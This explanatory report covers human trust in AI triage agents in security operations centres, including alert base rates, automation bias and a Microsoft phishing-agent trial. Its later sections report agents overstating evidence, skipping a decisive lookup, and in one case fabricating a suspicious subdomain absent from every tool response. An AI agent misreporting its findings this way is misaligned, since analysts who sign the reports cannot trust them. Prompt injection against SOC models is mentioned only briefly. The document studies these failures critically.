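# Interfaces and trust between AI systems and human security operators

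## What security operators do and what trust in automation means

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack. Companies, government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure either run their own SOC or hire one as a service. Its staff, most of whom are called analysts, spend much of their time judging alerts, which are short automatic notices that some activity matches a pattern attackers often produce. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. The analyst who closes an alert is responsible for that decision, even if software helped to make it.

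Software has long handled monitoring in the SOC, and it now makes some of the judgments too. Its designers therefore face two connected problems. They have to work out what to show analysts so that they decide well, and how to get analysts to rely on the software about as much as its performance warrants. Psychologists and engineers studied the second problem in cockpits, ships and factories long before SOCs used language models, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

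### One alert, from log to response

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports about fourteen months of fieldwork at a university SOC, during which two doctoral students worked regular shifts as analysts. In one ticket it describes, a Windows computer on the network made an encrypted request to a public IP-lookup service, a website that tells visitors their own internet address. The request triggered one of the SOC's signatures (fixed detection rules). The site is harmless, but the SOC had a rule for this kind of traffic because infostealers (malware that steals passwords and other data) use such sites to report a victim's address.

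Activity of this sort is recorded as events, which are lines in a log. Several kinds of detector read them: intrusion detection systems on the network, endpoint detection and response software on individual machines, and rules in the security information and event management (SIEM) platform, which collects logs centrally and lets analysts search them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports of large companies feeding tens to hundreds of billions of events a day into a SIEM. The detectors produce a queue of alerts from these events.

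A tier-1 analyst triages alerts from the queue, closing each one or escalating it. At the university, this usually required a chain of lookups in which each query depended on the previous answer. The analyst checked the outside address against threat-intelligence services, then searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it. The analyst then used a table of address leases to match the machine's temporary network address to a device name, and looked up the device's owner in a separate portal. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and a small fraction of the time on judgement. In the IP-lookup case, the analyst found nothing tying the computer to malware and closed the ticket as benign.

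If the evidence had pointed the other way, the alert would have gone up a tier. Ndichu and colleagues assign incident investigation to tier 2, and forensics and threat hunting (searching for intruders whom no alert has revealed) to tier 3. The division of work varies between SOCs, and some accounts put hunting at tier 2. Response comes last. Analysts disable an account or block traffic, often following a playbook of set steps, some of which orchestration software can carry out by itself.

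Machine learning is now used at nearly every stage of this route. Anomaly detectors supplement the fixed rules by flagging departures from normal behaviour. At later stages, other models suppress probable false alarms, rank the remaining alerts and group those that seem to belong to the same attack. Language models were first used as assistants that answer questions. Banstola and colleagues summarise a log of 3,090 queries from 45 analysts, who used these assistants to interpret raw data and tidy their writing but made the decisions themselves.

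Agents go further because they choose their own lookups. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) tests a halfway design, in which several language models choose some of the actions within a defined pipeline. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) sets a harder task, in which the agent starts from a single alert and has to search a live SIEM for evidence before closing or escalating it. The university's own agent, the Companion, ran the chain of lookups and drafted the closing report, with read-only access to the SOC's systems. It got the answer wrong on the IP-lookup ticket. The alert text linked to a page about one infostealer as documentation for the rule, and the Companion treated that infostealer as if it had been found on the computer, even though its draft also recorded that no matching process had run there. The analyst overrode the Companion's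 answer.

Practitioners' opinions of language models depend on the task. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners in 17 organisations. Most valued the models for writing reports and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some of these views concern models well behind the current ones. Other views would still apply to a better model. One manager's tool kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look exactly like it and nobody had given the model the backup schedule. One company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated the triage of "impossible traveler" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short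 time.

### Four measures of accuracy

Any discussion of how far to rely on a detector needs some way of counting its mistakes. Suppose a detector examines 1,050 events, of which 50 are malicious (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Total | 100 | 950 | 1,050 |

- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are malicious: 40 / 100, or 40%.
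- **Recall**, also known as sensitivity, is the share of malicious items that the detector flags: 40 / 50, or 80%.
- **False alarm rate** is the share of raised alerts that are not attacks: 60 / 100, or 60%. It is always one minus precision.
- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless events that the detector wrongly flags: 60 / 1,000, or 6%.

The last two measures are easy to confuse. Both describe the same 60 mistakes, but here they differ by a factor of ten. A supplier can truthfully advertise a 6% false positive rate to a SOC where most alerts will turn out to be false. The gap between the two measures widens as attacks become rarer.

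Denominators also vary between authors. Ndichu and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of benign alerts that the analyst labels malicious, counting only alerts that detectors have already raised, so it measures the analyst's errors and not the detector's. They also add the uninvestigated rate, which the table doesn't include. This is the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, and it matters because even a detector with excellent recall gives no protection if nobody reads its alerts.

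### Trust and reliance

The analyst who overrode the Companion's draft may well have continued to trust it, because trust and reliance are different. The standard account of the difference is a review by Lee and See (2004), *Trust in automation*. They define trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to loss. Reliance is behaviour, and they link it to trust using a model from social psychology in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. Operators who trust a tool may still not use it because starting it takes more effort than it saves. Their workload and confidence in their own skill also affect what they do, whatever their level of trust.

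So a questionnaire about trust is a weak predictor of what people will do. A presentation hosted by the US National Academies describes the correlation between trust and dependence as positive but often low, and warns against using trust, which is easy to measure, as a proxy for dependence. Reliance also comes in degrees, because people sometimes use a system's evidence without accepting its conclusion. Across 108 tickets, the university's analysts reused text from the Companion's draft in 98, but agreed with its verdict in 72 and kept its recommended action in 74. The six analysts were experienced and chose which tickets to give the Companion, so the figures are weak evidence of how often SOCs in general would accept an agent's work.

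Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped. They trace it mostly to false alarms, which multiply when designers set a detector's threshold without considering how rare the target is. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without considering the effect on the people who operate it. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. It drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is that some operators at paper mills rejected the automated controllers.

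Calibration is the remedy for both. In Lee and See's terms, trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do; overtrust exceeds that and distrust falls short of it. Resolution and specificity also matter. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, so that a large drop in performance produces a large drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time or to the system as a whole. For example, of 40 alerts that the Companion marked uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign, and 15 of those came from one rule about a tunnelling service, which students on that network commonly set up on their own devices. An analyst who knows this can discount the "uncertain" label on alerts from that rule and take it seriously on others.

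Lee and See group the information that supports trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. For example, an analyst who trusts a detector only for its good record has no other reason to trust it once it makes mistakes.

### Where trust comes from

Hoff and Bashir (2015) sort trust by its origin into three layers, which Marsh and Dibben had proposed earlier. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. According to *Trust in automated vehicles*, it is a stable trait that exists before any contact with the system, and researchers have linked it to age, gender, culture and personality. The evidence on culture is mixed. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70% of respondents in China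 said they trusted AI, against 25% in the United States, but also an earlier study of attitudes to robots in which Americans were the most positive. People disposed to trust automation can still monitor it carefully. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the comparison group caught 18.7%.

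Situational trust depends on the task, the surroundings and the operator's confidence at the time. One security specialist told Thurner and colleagues about a log from a Cisco wireless controller, a device the specialist did not know. The specialist could not make sense of the log's structure, so they gave a language model the device's documentation and then the log. This helped a great deal, but people are also least able to notice a wrong answer when the material is unfamiliar to them.

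Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system itself. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes how the model divides this layer into initial learned trust, which a person holds before using the system, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during use. Inherited trust, which is not a standard term in the literature, is trust that an operator takes from an employer, colleague, supplier or earlier system before having any evidence of their own. It belongs with initial learned trust. The closest idea in Lee and See is their discussion of how reputation, gossip and professional roles lead people to trust someone they have never dealt with.

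### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias and complacency are two kinds of over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without seeking or weighing evidence against it. Complacency is a failure to watch the automation closely enough to notice when it goes wrong. Researchers usually treated them separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and explained them together through attention. The review found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, as is common in a SOC.

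The kind of error helps to distinguish automation bias from complacency. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied what people do when automation first fails after a run of correct performance. Incorrect advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. In a SOC, an analyst would show automation bias by closing a real intrusion because the agent's draft labelled it benign. Complacency leaves less trace, because a filter drops the alert and nobody searches the logs when the queue looks quiet.

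The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed had learned from conventional SOC work to dread false positives, which take up hours of their time. As they handed more work to language models, they became more concerned about missing attacks because they relied too much on the models' output.

### Why calibration is hard in security

People calibrate their trust by seeing how often a system is right, but analysts in a SOC have few chances to do this because real attacks are scarce. In one large SOC whose data Ndichu and colleagues cite, about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. If alerts were assigned at random, an analyst who handled fifty a shift would see one of these about every two hundred shifts, so a tool that labelled every alert benign would appear accurate for most of a year.

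Analysts also get uneven feedback on their mistakes. When they escalate a harmless alert, a colleague at the next tier investigates and finds the mistake, but when they close a real attack, the ticket leaves the queue and the correction comes months later or never. *The Dynamics of Trust in Cyberdomains* (Hoffman, Lee and colleagues, 2009) describes a related problem, which is that people can sometimes observe how well automation performs only while they are relying on it. Someone who gives up on a tool after a bad week may never learn that it has improved.

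Careful review may not settle whether the analyst or the agent was right, and analysts cannot match their trust to an agent's accuracy when experts disagree about the answer. On seven of the university's tickets, the Companion's draft labeled the activity malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Banstola and colleagues judged only the IP-lookup case a clear error by the agent. The other six could be judged either way, and five of those depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation against a malicious signature.

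Unlike paper mill operators, security operators face opponents who study their automation for weaknesses. Hoffman and colleagues note that clever intruders keep a network running normally so that they can manipulate its data without anyone noticing. The logs that an analyst would use to check a detector may therefore be false. Konaev and colleagues add that attackers can corrupt the data from which a machine-learning system learns, or craft inputs that fool it, so a system that did well against past attacks may not do as well against an opponent who has studied it. Language models add another weakness because they read text that outsiders can write, and an attacker can plant instructions in it. Thurner and colleagues left this technique, called prompt injection, off the list of risks they presented to their interviewees, but the interviewees kept raising it.

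## Choosing which alerts a person sees

Nobody in a SOC reads every event, and in a large SOC nobody reads every alert. A detection threshold, a suppression rule, a ranking model or an agent that closes tickets determines what reaches an analyst. Analysts struggle to find attacks when too much gets through, but if too much is held back, they miss some attacks and may not find out for months. Most research has focused on reducing the number of alerts analysts see. Far less has focused on the alerts that a system closes without showing anyone, although agents now close many of them.

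### The base-rate sum

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained why even a very accurate detector floods its operators. Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, make 20 malicious records. Suppose the site's detector has a recall of 0.99 and a false positive rate of 0.001. It flags 0.99 × 20 malicious records, which is about 20, and 0.001 × 999,980 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. Its precision is 20 / 1,020, or about 2%. In general:

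precision = (recall × attacks) / (recall × attacks + false positive rate × harmless events)

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision at recall 0.99 | Precision at recall 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 17% | 12% |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 66% | 58% |

Recall hardly matters to this sum. A detector that misses 30% of the malicious records has only slightly worse precision than one that misses 1%, whereas a tenfold cut in the false positive rate changes the queue completely. (Axelsson calls the false positive rate the "false alarm rate".)

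People tend to judge a result by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the condition is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

Grouping records reduces the workload but doesn't improve precision. If the detector treats ten related records as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, two of them attacks. The same false positive rate now produces 100 false alerts instead of 1,000, but there are only two true alerts, so precision is still 2%.

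When attacks are this rare, nearly all the alerts a detector clears are harmless, however bad the detector is. A supplier's report that almost all cleared alerts were harmless is therefore very little evidence that the tool works well.

Axelsson assumed that operators would tolerate a queue in which half the alerts were false, and he thought even that assumption was generous. The figure came from research on power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had tested this in computer security.

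In real queues, far more than half of the alerts are false. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed about 115 million network alerts collected over four years from the SOC of a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The 0.01% figure that Ndichu and colleagues cite comes from the same SOC. Its nine members faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, although from 2020 a router handled some automatically by blocking the addresses involved.

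Even 0.01% overstates the number of attacks. The SOC's forensic reports record 11 successful attacks in the period. In one, an intruder got into a server through a misconfigured database and used the server to attack other machines. The login attempts alone set off 1,069 alerts, which good grouping would have shown to an analyst as one item. Better filtering would not have revealed four of the 11 attacks, because the network alerts could not detect them.

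### False alarms and benign triggers

A detector can work as intended and still raise an alert about harmless activity. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The title comes from a lead analyst who put the share of false positives at 99%. The researchers found that people used the term for two different things. In a false alarm, the tool reports a security event that didn't happen. In a benign trigger, the rule matches the activity it was written to match, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for that activity. Most of the 99% were benign triggers.

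One interviewee described a signature that detects outdated versions of Java. It is always right, but it fires constantly because so many companies run outdated Java. In another case, a customer sold furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also the database command for deleting a table, so every sale set off the alarm for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a website's input. The analysts thought the signature was poor but could not switch it off.

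False alarms and benign triggers need different remedies. A better model or a higher threshold can reduce false alarms. Handling benign triggers requires facts about the organisation, such as which machines have to run old software, what the shop sells and when the backups run. Often someone nearby knows these facts. One SOC wasted effort on a surge of unusual diagnostic traffic because somebody had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. The networking team, at the next desks, could not explain the traffic either. A filter with access to a record of such changes could have closed the alerts at once. But an intruder can take advantage of an exception for a benign trigger, for example by copying data out during the backup window so that it looks like the backup.

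Yang and colleagues found that 49% of alerts at their SOC were benign triggers and at least 27% were attack attempts, meaning hostile activity that failed. The queue's precision is 0.01% if only successful attacks count and at least 27% if any hostile activity does. The lower figure is the relevant one for an analyst looking for a compromised machine, but a colleague who maintains a list of addresses to block can use every failed attempt. If analysts closed failed attacks, tolerated Java installations and detector errors under one label, a model trained on those tickets will learn to treat all three alike.

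### How a poor queue affects the people who read it

In 2013 attackers stole customers' card data from Target, an American retailer. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the company's new detection tool had flagged the malware, and analysts in Bangalore had passed the alert to the SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The staff may have been sceptical because so many earlier alarms had been false, but one breach seen in hindsight can't establish that.

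Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, ran the kind of experiment that was missing when Axelsson wrote. They asked 52 volunteers at a university in North Carolina, most of them students, to decide whether to escalate each of 50 "impossible traveler" alerts. Each alert showed the two cities, the counts of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider and the likelihood that the user was on a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location. A playbook gave typical travel times and advice. One group had 25 true and 25 false alerts (a 50% false alarm rate), and the other had 7 true and 43 false (86%). The researchers did not tell participants the false alarm rate or whether their answers were right.

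The group with more false alarms had a median precision of 0.33, compared with 0.80 in the other group, and took about 40% longer (18.8 versus 13.4 minutes). Recall did not differ significantly.

The lower base rate of true alerts, rather than worse judgement, accounts for nearly all of the fall in precision. A typical participant in the 50% group escalated about 21 of the 25 true alerts and 5 of the 25 false ones. Someone with the same skill who faced 7 true and 43 false alerts would escalate about 6 true and 9 false, for a precision of 0.4. The group that faced that mix came close to this, with a median precision of 0.33 and a mean of 0.42. Both groups made the same share of correct decisions, about three in four, but the group with more false alerts took 21 seconds per alert, against 16 for the other. Layman and Roden suggest that this group was slower because it saw too few real attacks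 to learn what one looks like. False alerts may also take longer to judge, but the published analysis doesn't test this.

The recall result is weaker than it sounds because each participant in the 86% group had only seven true alerts to find, so a single miss lowered their recall by 14 percentage points. Mean recall was 0.69 in that group and 0.78 in the other, and a study of this size could easily fail to confirm a real difference of about that size. Some participants may also have kept their recall up by escalating whenever they were in doubt, and one said afterwards that they had done this. Analysts at outsourced SOCs told Alahmadi and colleagues that they too raise doubtful alarms with customers, for fear of looking incompetent or being fined.

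Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, did find that people miss more attacks when attacks are rare. Their participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the rate, so each halving of the rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount. The two experiments need not conflict. Layman and Roden point out that 14% of alerts were true even in their queue with more false alarms, and that the effect may appear only at much lower rates. The size of Sawyer and Hancock's effect is uncertain, because their participants were office workers in a simulation and each saw only about three attacks at the 1% rate. But their study is the closer guide to a raw SOC queue, where the rates are far below 1%.

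They call the result a prevalence paradox, in which a person gets worse at catching the remaining attacks as automation stops more of them. This applies to a mail filter, which removes attacks from what people see. A triage filter instead removes harmless alerts, so attacks make up more of the queue and should be easier to spot. The paradox then applies to the alerts the filter has cleared, where attacks are rarer than in the unfiltered queue.

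### Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI triage agent with professional analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. The agent reads emails that employees have reported as suspicious, labels each one malicious or not, and writes a short justification. Most reported emails are harmless. In a random sample of 93 reported by Microsoft staff, experts found 11 malicious emails.

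The trial had 167 outside analysts, each with a queue of 25 emails and a folder of evidence for every email. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The "aware" group (56) saw the emails that the agent had flagged first. They also saw its verdicts and reasons, and a note that about 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its non-malicious ones were correct.
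- The "blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same kind of order as the aware group, with no mention of an agent.

Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and a malicious email earned four times as many points as a harmless one.

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, which left no mistakes for analysts to catch, so Bono added some. Each queue contained one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and a plausible justification taken from a harmless email, and one harmless email that the agent appeared to have flagged. This lowered the agent's precision and recall to 0.8, which is close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples.

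All three groups read their whole queue. Bono then calculated what would have happened if the analysts had seen only the flagged emails, which is the product's default. On that basis, the aware group would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Showing only the flagged emails accounted for 83% of the gain, and the verdicts and explanations accounted for the other 17%.

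Most of this gain comes from reading fewer emails. When 12% of reports are malicious, a perfect filter shortens the queue by a factor of about eight before anyone opens an email. The figure of 6.5 assumes a perfect filter because the agent scored perfectly on the 93 emails. Only 11 of those were malicious, too few to show that the agent is perfect. An agent with a true recall of about 0.76 would still catch all 11 one time in twenty. With precision and recall at 0.8, the gain falls to 5.0, or to 3.1 if the share of malicious reports also rises to 20%. Those are still large savings, and 5.0 is probably a fairer headline figure than 6.5.

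In Microsoft's launch announcement, *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, Pinkston (2025) reports that the agent "identified 6.5X more malicious alerts", omitting "per analyst minute" from the original claim. The control group found 79% of the malicious emails without help, so nobody could have found 6.5 times as many. The announcement also advertises a 77% improvement in accuracy, which is a rise from 0.53 to 0.93 in the F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall. This figure again assumes a perfect agent. With the agent at 0.8, the rise is 48%, entirely from higher precision. Recall was 0.70 with the agent and 0.79 without it, a difference too small for the trial to distinguish from chance.

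The planted errors show how the verdicts affected people:

| | Verdict shown | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails that the agent flagged: analyst agreed | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless emails that the agent cleared: analyst agreed | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless emails that the agent wrongly flagged: analyst called them malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious emails that the agent wrongly cleared: analyst missed them | 46% | 17% |

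Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. They did spend about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group. But each analyst saw only one wrongly flagged email, so the trial could not have ruled out a considerable effect. The 6-point difference is compatible with anything from a small benefit to an increase of about 25 points.

A wrong "not malicious" verdict has a much clearer effect. Analysts who saw this verdict on a malicious email missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. Each group made only about 50 such judgements, on a pool of ten emails, so the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 12 to 46 percentage points. The order of the queue may also explain some of the gap. In the aware group, the wrongly cleared email always came after the flagged ones, among 19 harmless emails, while in the control group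 it could appear anywhere. The blind group had the same queue order as the aware group but saw no verdicts. Comparing these two groups could have separated the effect of the verdict from that of the order, but Bono reports only the comparison with the control group.

### Reviewing what the agent cleared

The trial shows that people review emails badly when they can see the agent's verdict. The control group caught 83% of the same planted misses. Bono infers that people need not look at the emails the agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with it anyway, but the result is as much a reason to hide the verdict as to stop reviewing.

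If 120 of 1,000 reported emails are malicious, an agent with precision and recall of 0.8 flags 120 emails, 96 of them malicious, and clears 880, of which 24 are malicious. The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of how many malicious emails each way of reviewing those 880 would catch and how long it would take. The paper's reading times are labelled as seconds, but they match its totals only if they are minutes. Analysts who were given the verdict took about 1.8 minutes over a harmless email and 2.8 over a malicious one, and the control group took 2.4 and 1.9.

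| Review of the 880 cleared emails | Malicious emails caught, of 24 | False alarms | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All, with the verdict shown | 13 | 120 | 27 hours |
| All, without the verdict | 20 | 300 | 35 hours |
| A random tenth, without the verdict | 2 | 30 | 3.5 hours |

By comparison, reviewing the 120 flagged emails takes about five hours and finds 84 malicious ones. A SOC without the agent would need 39 hours to review all thousand and would find about 95. So a SOC that uses the agent and never reviews the cleared emails saves about 34 hours and finds about 11 fewer malicious emails. Many managers would accept that tradeoff for reported phishing, because the person who reported the email already distrusts it. Colleagues who received the same message may not, however.

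Full review without the verdict catches the most malicious emails, but it would take about 4.4 hours for each one caught, assuming a second look at a flagged email takes ten minutes. Reading accounts for under two of those hours. The rest is spent checking the 320 emails that the reviewers would flag, including false alarms, which adds 53 hours in total. Reviewers who see the verdict raise fewer false alarms, which lowers the time to 3.8 hours per malicious email caught. Either way, full review is justified only if a SOC considers catching an otherwise missed phishing email worth about half a day of an analyst's time.

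Twenty is also probably too high. One in five emails in the control group's queue was malicious, compared with one in 37 of the cleared emails. The lower rate is within the range where Sawyer and Hancock found that people missed more attacks. Hiding the verdict is also difficult, because analysts assigned to check cleared emails know that the agent cleared them. To prevent this, a SOC would have to mix cleared emails into the ordinary queue and hide the verdicts on flagged emails too, at least until the analyst had recorded a judgement. Analysts would then lose some of the speed they gain from seeing the verdicts.

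Blind review of a random sample has the strongest case for this product. Reading a tenth of the cleared emails takes 3.5 hours and catches about two malicious ones, which is too few to justify the time if the aim is to catch phishing. But it measures how many malicious emails the agent misses, which a SOC can't learn from the flagged emails. If a sample of 88 contains two malicious emails, the number in all 880 could plausibly be anything from 2 to 70. After ten such batches, with 20 malicious emails found among the 880 sampled, the estimate narrows to between about 12 and 31 per batch, before any allowance for what the reviewers themselves overlook. The second look at emails that reviewers flag matters even more here, since most of them will be harmless and would otherwise inflate the count. The sample must also be random, because a SOC that instead checks the emails the agent was least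 sure about may catch more attacks but can't estimate the total from them.

### Cleared alerts other than phishing

The trial supports leaving cleared emails unread only where a miss would do little harm and the agent is known to perform well. But according to Microsoft's documentation, a preview version of the same agent already handles some identity and cloud alerts, and resolves those it judges to be false alarms. One of these alerts is for an account taken over by attackers who tried common passwords on many accounts. If the agent wrongly closes that alert, it misses an intruder who already has access. The phishing trial provides no evidence about how often this would happen or how well analysts would catch it.

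Other agents' results vary widely. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tests five common ways of organising a language model's investigation on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, leaving about 90 among the roughly 1,100 alerts it closed, and the worst missed 70.2%. The agents did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one, although a closed alert is not checked again.

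The researchers' own design uses one agent to challenge a proposed verdict and another to decide, and it requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed about 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. On those figures, under 1% of the closed alerts were attacks. But 220 of the attack alerts came from two rules about failed web requests during the attacker's early scanning. Only two alerts recorded the attacker gaining higher privileges on a machine, the step a SOC would least like to miss, so an agent could get both wrong and still have a miss rate of 3.1%.

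In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of how deeply agents investigate security incidents, an agent also missed few attacks (14 of 475, or 2.9%), but it escalated 85 of 319 false alarms, or 27%. Attacks made up 60% of the test cases. In a queue where one alert in 10,000 is an attack, an agent that escalates 27% of harmless alerts would send analysts more than 2,600 false alarms for each real attack. The agent that missed 3.1% of attacks would send about 120, since it escalated only about 1.2% of the harmless alerts in its test.

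Suppliers more often publish how frequently people agree with the agent. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour in Stellar Cyber's agentic auto triage trials* (2026) gives the company's figures from 124 days in customers' networks. The software closed 8,047 alerts as false positives, 64% of its verdicts, and escalated 1,875. Human reviewers agreed with it 99.7% of the time. The phishing trial suggests that if reviewers could see the software's verdicts, they would have agreed with many of its mistakes too. Where attacks are rare, agreement about closed alerts would be high even if the software missed most attacks. Despite the high agreement, the company keeps human review because it says a single wrong call could grow into a disaster.

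### A model of analyst capacity

Human review can also remove true detections. In *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) model this mathematically but have not tested the model against data from any SOC. In the model, three layers of detectors together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts then review a share of the flagged events, confirming 90% of the attacks and mistakenly confirming 5% of the harmless events. The system acts automatically on flagged events that nobody reviews.

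| Share of flagged alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

More review cuts false alarms almost twentyfold but also lowers detection, because analysts wrongly dismiss a tenth of the real attacks they are shown. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that full review is not the best policy for detection and that a SOC should look for an intermediate level of review.

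The result depends on what happens to unread alerts. In the model, the system treats them as attacks and responds, so a reviewer can only remove detections. In many SOCs, unread alerts sit in the queue. If only that assumption changed, 12% review would catch about 11% of attacks and full review 88.5%, so more review would be better at every level. The low-review setting also looks less attractive once its false alarms have consequences, because a system that acted on 12.6% of all harmless events would lock out users and block ordinary traffic all day. Analysts in the model see only flagged alerts, so the model can't show how many of the missed attacks they would find by reading a sample of the rest.

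## Collecting evidence and presenting it so that operators can check it

Most of an analyst's work on an alert is finding out what it refers to. An alert usually gives two network addresses, a time and the name of the rule that fired. The rest of the evidence sits in systems with different logins, query languages and time zones. An agent can collect it in a few minutes, but the analyst who signs the closing report still has to decide how far to trust the agent's findings. If checking them means repeating the lookups, the agent has saved very little time.

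### The lookups behind one alert

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, follow one alert from November 2025 at the university SOC where analysts later used the Companion. An intrusion detection system had seen encrypted traffic between the university and an outside address. The traffic matched a signature for a backdoor called SteamCleanup, which the signature linked to the domain rt-guard.com. An analyst who works such an alert by hand makes five lookups:

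| Question | Where the analyst looks | Answer on this ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Did the connection happen? | Network logs in Splunk, a SIEM | Yes, several times |
| Is the destination known to be bad? | VirusTotal, a website that collects the verdicts of many security scanners | 17 of 95 scanners flagged the domain, none the address |
| Which internal address was behind the university's public one? | Security logs in Microsoft Sentinel, another SIEM | One private address |
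| Which device held that address at the time? | Records of address leases | A hardware address and a device name |
| Who owns the device? | The university's user directory | A named person with a Windows computer |

The lease lookup needs the right time because the network gives the same address to different devices during a day. The alert used UTC and the lease records used US Eastern time, so an analyst who forgot to convert could have blamed the device that held the address five hours later.

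The agent made the same lookups and drafted a report, which concluded that the computer was probably compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain. Banstola and colleagues present this as a success. The conclusion may well be right, but the evidence supports some parts better than others. The agent called the domain a confirmed SteamCleanup server because 17 scanners had flagged it, but those detections don't link the domain to SteamCleanup. That name came from the signature, and none of the five lookups examined what was running on the computer. A reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell which parts the agent found and which were assumptions carried over from the alert.

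On another ticket, the agent skipped the lookup that would have settled the case. A rule had flagged a possible SQL injection disguised with the database function REVERSE. The agent took the signature and some bad reputation reports as strong evidence, called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the machine. When the analyst asked it to look at the traffic itself, the agent found a request for an ordinary picture with "Reverse(1)" in its file name and changed its verdict to a likely false alarm.

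The instructions printed with the paper tell the agent to inspect web traffic and not to rely too much on VirusTotal. Banstola and colleagues don't say whether that line was written before the mistake or in response to it. Either way, an analyst can't tell from the instructions whether the agent inspected the traffic, but can tell from a report that includes the traffic or records that the agent never fetched it.

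### Keeping a record of the evidence

The Companion alternates between reasoning about what evidence is still missing and calling a tool to find it, a design called ReAct. Its tools are read-only, so a bad run wastes an investigation but can't disable an account or alter a log. The model runs on a machine inside the SOC, so internal addresses and people's names don't go to an outside model provider. The interface shows each step, tool call and raw response during the run and keeps them afterwards, so an analyst can find the query behind a claim.

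Analysts need that record because a model can write a sentence that no lookup supports. Banstola and colleagues report one such fabrication in the 108 tickets of their field study. The alert concerned a domain that matched the naming pattern of a tunnelling service. The Companion's draft listed a specific subdomain matching that pattern as suspicious, although the subdomain appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool's response. It looked just like a real finding, and the analyst discovered the fabrication only by asking where the domain had come from.

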